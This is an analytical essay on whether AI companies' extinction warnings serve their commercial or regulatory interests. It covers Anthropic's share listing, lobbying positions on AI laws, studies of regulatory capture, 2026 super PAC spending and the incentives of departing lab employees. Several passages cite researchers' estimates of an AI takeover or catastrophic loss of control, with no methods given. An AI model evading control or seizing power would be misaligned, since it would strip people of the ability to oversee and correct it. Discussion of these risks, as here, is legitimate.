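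On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduced his message. The promise went further than the prospectus as Mowshowitz describes it, in which Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators but treated other measures to slow down as a task for the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz, the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI, which is one of the things worried researchers fear most.

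Amodei is at least able to keep his promise, because the seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes and outside shareholders can't remove him for slowing down. The founders also can't warn the public and then quickly sell their shares, because they must keep them for up to a year after the listing. Other employees could sell up to 10% of theirs on the first day.

### Present harms and whom the press quotes

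Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the September warnings had revived talk of existential risk and drawn attention away from present dangers, such as military systems that already use AI to kill people. Data centres, surveillance and hacking are also awkward subjects for the companies. The warnings can distract from these subjects whether or not anyone intends them to, because newspapers have limited space and give executives a good deal of it.

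If the warnings did distract the public, they had stopped doing so by the midterm elections seven weeks later. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The Democrat who won South Carolina's Senate race had called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, thought people disliked the data centres and had also heard that AI would take their jobs "and maybe kill us all". He treated these complaints as adding to one another, as did Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who used his victory speech to attack technology billionaires for building bunkers while they warned of extinction.

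But elections can't show what the newspapers would have printed if Amodei had kept quiet. A better test would be to take a random sample of articles about AI from before and after 12 September and record the harm each one discussed. If a smaller share of the later articles discussed surveillance or military AI, and other news did not explain the fall, that would support Shoker's claim. Researchers would also need to count the articles, because total coverage of AI may have grown, and present harms could then have received more articles but a smaller share of the coverage.

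Researchers could use the same sample to measure reach by recording where each person quoted works or used to work. For example, apart from company representatives and politicians, the Associated Press inquiry drew on five people with views about the labs. Two of them, Shoker and Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and a third, Stosz, works for an organisation that tests models with the labs. The others were Rolfes and Andrew Strait, who had recently left Britain's AI Security Institute. All five raised doubts about the companies or about how anyone tests their systems, so their opinions fit the outside-critics claim. But having worked inside a lab seems to help critics get into the newspaper, which makes the claim look weaker. One article can't establish that pattern, and reporters have a good reason to call people who know how the labs work.

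### Positions on particular laws

If companies use fear to get rules that shut out competitors, they should support strict laws on catastrophic risk. Governments have now considered several such laws. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU AI Act is much broader, but it has a section on general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply with that section by following a code of practice.

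| Law | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and said the matter belonged to the federal government | Google and Meta opposed it; Musk supported it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it before it passed | Asked the state to exempt companies that had signed similar federal or European commitments | Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it |
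| New York RAISE Act (2025) | A co-founder criticised an early version; the company welcomed the final one and asked for a federal law | Welcomed the final version and asked for a federal law | Leading the Future, a political committee with technology donors, campaigned against one of its authors |
| EU AI Act | Signed the code of practice | Lobbied for lighter treatment of general-purpose models in 2022; signed the code in 2025 | Google signed the code; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security; Meta refused |
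| State laws in 2026 | Gave money to a group that wants stronger safeguards | Its president funded Leading the Future, which wants federal rules to override state laws | Meta backed committees that attack "doomers" |

Musk supported SB 1047, which was consistent with his warnings about AI. Anthropic's record is also mostly consistent with its statements, though its support for the bill was lukewarm and came only after legislators had weakened the text. OpenAI's lobbying differs most from what it has said publicly. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license powerful models, but the following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which didn't even require a licence. A single federal rule might be better than fifty state ones, as OpenAI says, but Congress hadn't passed one, so in practice OpenAI's position meant having no binding rule.

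In 2024, Lovely concluded that most of the AI industry didn't want regulation "no matter what they may have said to the contrary", and that Newsom had given in to political and industry pressure. Newsom's veto is probably the clearest case in the table of companies influencing policy, and the companies that got their way had opposed a bill about catastrophic risk.

The laws that did pass are poor barriers to competition. The heaviest duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a new company can grow quite large before they apply to it. A firm that wanted to keep out small rivals would ask for rules that burden small companies most. Kinzinger's worry about evaluators is more reasonable, because Amodei wants them in every frontier lab, and a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a new one. Whether that would shield large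 companies from competition would depend on who pays for the evaluators and how the law defines a frontier lab. Kinzinger also thought the proposal "might genuinely be a good idea".

In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that an AI accident, even at another company, could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. Companies routinely include such warnings, and their lawyers would not let them say that regulation will ruin their competitors. Still, the warning is some evidence against the view that Anthropic spreads fear in order to be regulated.

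### Two studies of regulatory capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, asked experts how the industry influences American policy. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Under their definition, lobbying for a law counts as regulatory capture only if it succeeds and the law is bad.

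Most of the experts feared that regulatory capture would bring weak rules or none, whereas public accusations of capture usually assume that big companies want strict rules. The experts described companies asking for special exemptions, or for rules that moved duties from a model's developers to the businesses that use it. During negotiations over the EU AI Act, companies had tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing power threshold at which a model counted as advanced. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence the companies had.

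The experts' answers about methods give more support to the corporate-interest claim. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which subjects policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and influence over the media in 7. In another 7, the experts said that officials defer to the companies because of their prestige. A chief executive who talks about extinction at a Senate hearing is setting the agenda, whether or not he intends to. Some experts feared rules that stressed certain goals too much at the expense of others.

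These opinions came from a small group that the researchers found partly through their own contacts, and the interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047. Since then, the experts' fear of weak regulation has mostly proved correct, at least in California, where Newsom vetoed the stricter bill and signed the milder one.

A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate capture drawn from earlier research and media reports. The articles covered the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all between 2023 and 2025. The study found 249 instances of these patterns. The most common were attempts to control the story about regulation and ways of getting around existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

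Companies most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires light regulation. None of these arguments depends on fear of AI. If fear were the industry's main tool, we would expect appeals to it to be among the most common arguments, particularly since governments called the British summit of November 2023 to discuss extreme risks from advanced AI. Birhane and colleagues, who are severe critics of the industry, had no reason to hide evidence that it manufactures fear.

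The articles in the sample come from four events, two of them in the European Union, where a law was about to impose costs on companies. Executives facing a specific law naturally complain about red tape, whereas interviews with the heads of labs would contain more talk of extinction. Counts based on news articles also depend on what journalists noticed, and private lobbying is rarely reported. Appeals to fear would be harder to count than complaints about red tape, because a researcher has to decide whether someone who warns of disaster is manipulating the public or informing it. The sample also ends before September 2026, when several companies asked for rules at once.

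The findings of Birhane and colleagues fit the distraction theory better than the theory that companies want strict rules. A company can say in an interview that AI may end the world and have its trade association argue that rules for AI are needless bureaucracy, which avoids the awkwardness of telling the same minister both things.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the midterm elections, and both got much of their money from people in the AI industry. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Unless otherwise noted, the spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

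| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman of OpenAI ($25 million) | Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
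| On Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still to be called | 10 of 17 |

Other counts are lower. Stan cites a tracker that found AI committees spent $79 million on House and Senate races. Some of the difference comes from other races, such as the election for governor of Florida, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. In any case, the network that wants stronger rules spent at least as much as the one that opposes them, so the industry's money did not all support the same policy.

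Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent more than two-fifths of their money for the primaries on that one contest. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally. The victory also cost the network a second planned gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI employees protested so strongly.

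After that, the committees became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Many of Leading the Future's 41 winners were running in safe seats and had said little about AI, which makes the total less impressive. Public First backed fewer candidates, but they included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will sit in the House of Representatives.

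Public First is good evidence for the corporate-interest claim, if the claim is about effects on policy. Anthropic and its chief executive helped pay for a campaign to elect people who want the rules that Anthropic says it wants. Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its gifts on elections, but a gift for other purposes can free up other donors' money for elections. But if this is an attempt at regulatory capture, OpenAI's president and Meta were paying to stop it. Anyone who thinks that fear of AI serves the interests of large AI companies in general has to explain why they are on opposite sides.

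Both alliances are "unabashed promoters of AI", according to NDTV Profit. Neither campaigned for the halt that some of the most worried people want, and groups outside the two alliances had much less to spend. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates with AI industry backing, spent a little over $1 million against two congressional candidates, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The companies do disagree about regulation, but their money may have narrowed the choices voters heard about.

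Money bought less influence over the winners than the donors might have hoped. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, backed state AI laws that its funders oppose. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. But opponents of regulation don't need to win many elections. As a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out, an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a company that wants strict rules has to persuade both parties, while 41 senators are enough to block them.

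## What employees have said, and what some gave up to say it

Employees' departures from AI labs offer a rough test of whether a financial stake produces concern about AI risk. If it does, the concern should fade when they lose the stake, but it should last if they are worried for other reasons. The test is rough because the people who lose their stake aren't chosen at random.

Former employees are only a rough substitute for people with no financial stake, partly because they often keep the shares they have earned. Someone who has said publicly that AI may kill everyone also has a reason not to retract it, whatever first convinced them.

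### Hinton and Christiano

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that he was also getting too old for detailed technical work. He used to think that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 years away, but while Google was still paying him, the newest chatbots led him to think such machines were much closer.

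He is still concerned more than three years after giving up the salary. He has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 50%, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2026 he said that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, as Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reported. Leaving probably cost him little, though. Mills (2026) noted in *Scoop* that the researchers who resigned from Google over safety did so after years of work and presumably owned their shares by then.

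Paul Christiano has worked both inside and outside the AI industry. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, left to found the Alignment Research Center, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A day later he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

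Paul Christiano still expects much the same things to go wrong with AI, but much sooner. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Christiano's picture of the future, apart from the timing, was close to the one Christiano might have given in 2016, before he worked at OpenAI. When Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, according to Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. By November 2026, he saw a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow a government would exist within a year if there was no slowdown.

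His estimate of the danger may have risen too. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. In lectures in November 2026, he put it at something like a coin flip, though only if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (text in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He had no job at a lab for most of the time between those estimates, so a lab's pay probably didn't cause the change. If he kept equity from his first years at OpenAI, however, he had some financial stake throughout. He has also spent his career among the people whom Karpf accuses of convincing one another, and his job history doesn't rule out that influence.

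### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo published forecasts about AI on LessWrong before OpenAI hired him in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI wanted him to sign an exit agreement, and in May the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of these agreements in Vox.

Employees leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or to reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which is pay for work already done. The documents also let OpenAI exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which staff turned their equity into cash. Because OpenAI was not listed on a stock market, someone excluded from those sales might own equity worth millions of dollars on paper but be unable to spend any of it.

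The secrecy clause did the most damage to the public record. A former employee who had signed the agreement couldn't criticise the company or explain why he was silent, so outsiders couldn't tell him from someone who had left happy. Any count of the critics among OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 would probably have been too low.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, which Astral Codex Ten says could have cost him $2 million. On LessWrong, he wrote that he had given up equity, which he guessed would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the threat should not have been in the documents. The company then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo lost nothing. But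 he expected to lose the money when he refused, so his refusal is still evidence of how strongly he believed what he said.

His concern hasn't faded. In June 2024 he estimated a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and he now says there is about an 80% chance that it kills everyone. But he probably still had his stake, so these estimates are weak evidence of how concern changes when a stake disappears, and his refusal to sign is much better evidence.

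The agreements banned criticism of OpenAI but did not ban talk of extinction, which Altman had engaged in for years. A lab could welcome general warnings that AI may end the world while silencing anyone who calls that lab reckless. Such a policy fits the corporate-interest claim better than a ban on all alarming talk would. Kokotajlo risked his money to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still limit the evidence former employees can offer. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, says he will respect his agreement, although he wishes he could discuss "absolute figures" for the company's technical progress, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un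 gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026).

### What Coxon gave up

Coxon did not yet own any Anthropic equity when he resigned from the company on 8 September 2026. He told Mills that he had been there for four months and that employees must stay for six before their stock vests. Astral Codex Ten says he likely gave up millions of dollars in equity, but any equity he gave up had not vested. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, says he left before his shares "fully vested", which might suggest that he kept some. The French version, Boursorama's *Dingue de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), says he left before acquiring them.

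He therefore gave up the prospect of shares, and neither he nor Anthropic has said how many. Most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when Anthropic listed in November, according to Boursorama, so staying for a few years could well have been worth millions. If he had stayed another two months, he would presumably have received only a first instalment of the shares.

Coxon also owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked since 2023. He told Mills he had nothing more to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But if talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies in general, as the hype theory says, it would have raised the value of his OpenAI shares too. At Stanford on 9 November, a political scientist asked why he hadn't given them up. Coxon agreed they were "blood money" and said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later he promised to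 give everything he made from them to AI safety organisations. He has not disclosed what they are worth.

Coxon was not a campaigner before he resigned. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, but a former colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. A friend argued that this work could be dangerous and tried unsuccessfully to talk him out of it. Coxon assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if the world ever needed one. His alarm grew over the three years he was acquiring a stake, but the models were also improving faster than he had expected. His alarm has not faded since he left, and in November he warned that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027.

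Some supporters of rapid AI development call Coxon's exit part of a coordinated plot to win rules that favour the biggest companies. He says he decided alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Safety groups, some with funders connected to effective altruism, quickly spread what he said, which may partly explain why his post had over 115 million views by the next day. Their help doesn't explain why he left his job two months before it would have started paying him in shares.

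Karpf had predicted that Coxon would most likely have another job in AI safety within a week. Ten weeks later, Coxon was still only planning to work for a non-profit. He said at Stanford that he might have done more good by staying and might go back to a lab.

His story also partly supports the corporate-interest claim. Coxon said a chart in Anthropic's investor presentation was an important factor in his decision to leave. The chart runs to October 2026, so he had presumably seen earlier figures at work. It shows how improved methods reduce the computing power Anthropic needs to train its models, though the vertical axis has no numbers. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, told investors that the improvements multiply one another and could accelerate as Claude begins to find them itself. Anthropic was using the trend that frightened Coxon to attract investors, as Serazio's version of the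 claim would predict.

### The people who stayed

Coxon had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, about six weeks before he resigned. A copy of the list made on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total is about three times the number of people Olson counted in safety jobs at four labs, and the signatories include a recruiter, an account executive and an engineer from Meta's virtual-reality division. Support for the statement evidently extended well beyond safety teams, although someone can want a slower pace without fearing extinction.

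Signing carried little risk at Anthropic, since Amodei and several of his co-founders also signed. It may have taken more courage at Meta, which has backed political committees that attack "doomers", though the chief scientist of Meta AI signed. 267 people, or 24%, signed anonymously. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may dislike publicity.

At Stanford, Coxon said the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" because they want to prevent a mass exodus of employees. If he is right, executives have a commercial motive for sounding worried, but a different one from those critics usually allege. They would be voicing concern because their staff already felt it, and that motive would not explain the staff's own concern.

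Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, signed the statement and stayed at the company. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote on X that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he added that Anthropic had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one. Someone who considers such warnings hype could explain the first remark as advertising, but the second would be an odd way to promote a company two months before a share sale. Hubinger was still in his job in November, so Anthropic at least tolerates such talk. This counts against Mowshowitz's argument that companies discourage their staff from discussing the danger.

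In late September, the non-profit Palisade Research, which studies whether people can control advanced AI, released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They said their fears were sincere and not marketing, and that labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. He also said the companies could simply slow down, and that they exaggerated how much they needed one another's agreement to do so.

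Employees who were using their fears to sell a product would also deny that those fears were marketing. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. That is good advice about how much weight to give her word. Nanda said he stays because he thinks his work directly reduces the risk, which people in his position have an incentive to believe.

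Palisade says its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed tended to have something to say, and people from safety teams were overrepresented. It filmed 22 interviews and released 12 at first. The only interviewee from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee who now runs Palisade. Irving leads Resolution, the alignment organisation that received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, so he has a professional interest in the subject even without a lab's salary.

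### Stakes that go with scepticism

Yann LeCun has had a stake in AI for more than a decade and has never shared these fears. He joined Facebook in 2013 to run its AI research and left in late 2025 to start the company that Astral Codex Ten values at $3 billion. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, that engineers can build limits into a machine's goals, and that today's chatbots understand too little of the physical world to be on the path to human-level AI.

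Yann LeCun's opinions suit his interests. Meta released many of its models openly, and strict safety rules could have prevented that. His new company is developing an alternative to the technology behind chatbots, so it benefits when investors think chatbots are a dead end. But he published his plan for the alternative in 2022, three years before he started the company. Like the founders of Anthropic, he seems to have held the belief first and built a business on it. He still wasn't worried after he left Meta, but he had exchanged one financial stake for another, so his departure doesn't show what he would think without one.

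Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who also has a large stake in AI, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some of the industry's critics don't expect a catastrophe either. The researcher Gary Marcus, who has spent years attacking the labs' claims, sees no plausible way for humanity to go extinct in the near future.

### Who spoke against their own interest

Several of these statements look more costly than they were.

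| Speaker | What speaking cost or risked | What might offset the cost | Against financial interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | About $2 million, which he expected to lose | A public career as a forecaster; OpenAI's later promise not to cancel equity | Yes |
| Coxon | Anthropic shares due to start vesting in two months | Fame, and OpenAI shares until he gives the money away | Yes for Anthropic, less clearly for AI as a whole |
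| Hinton | A salary near the end of his career | Greater public influence | Only slightly |
| Christiano | No known loss | A seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation | No |
| Hubinger | His standing at Anthropic, and perhaps its share price | His chief executive largely agreed with Coxon | Partly, in admitting there was no plan |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Little at Anthropic, perhaps more at Meta | More than 1,100 colleagues signed too | Mostly not |
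| LeCun | Nothing, since calm suits his company | None needed | No |

Christiano's warnings are still useful evidence. He has described the danger in nearly the same way while working at OpenAI, running a non-profit, working in government and serving on a board, which would be hard to explain if his employer's interests determined his views.

### The people missing from the record

Suppose 1,000 people leave the labs in a year, 100 of them fear extinction, and 20 of those 100 say so publicly. The other 900 have no reason to publish a letter saying they left for ordinary reasons. Newspaper readers then hear from 20 leavers, all of them worried, although only 10% of leavers are. If exit agreements silence half of the 20, readers hear from ten, all still worried. Readers would then underestimate the number of worried leavers because of the agreements, but still overestimate their share because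 the unworried say nothing.

Some employees who leave AI labs also move to jobs where concern about AI is an advantage. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, which exists because people worry about AI, and later wrote that "we may not survive this." Even if his Anthropic salary first produced his concern, his new job could sustain it. But METR refuses money from AI labs, so working there would be an odd way to serve Anthropic's interests.

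Dismissals might make a better test, because the employee doesn't choose them. In October 2026, *AI #192*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, pointed to Wall Street Journal coverage of OpenAI firing three safety researchers. But people who choose safety research are usually worried already, and anyone a company has fired may hold a grudge. Following people who lost their jobs when a lab closed a whole department to save money would be more informative, if somebody had asked them about AI risk beforehand.

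An anonymous survey could also reach employees who are not worried. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is asking employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about their concerns and how they would disclose them. It plans to publish a report and has promised not to rank the companies, so respondents have little reason to flatter or punish an employer. Worried employees will probably still be more likely to respond, because the survey comes from an organisation for whistleblowers. AIWI could help readers allow for that by reporting how many employees it invited and how many declined.
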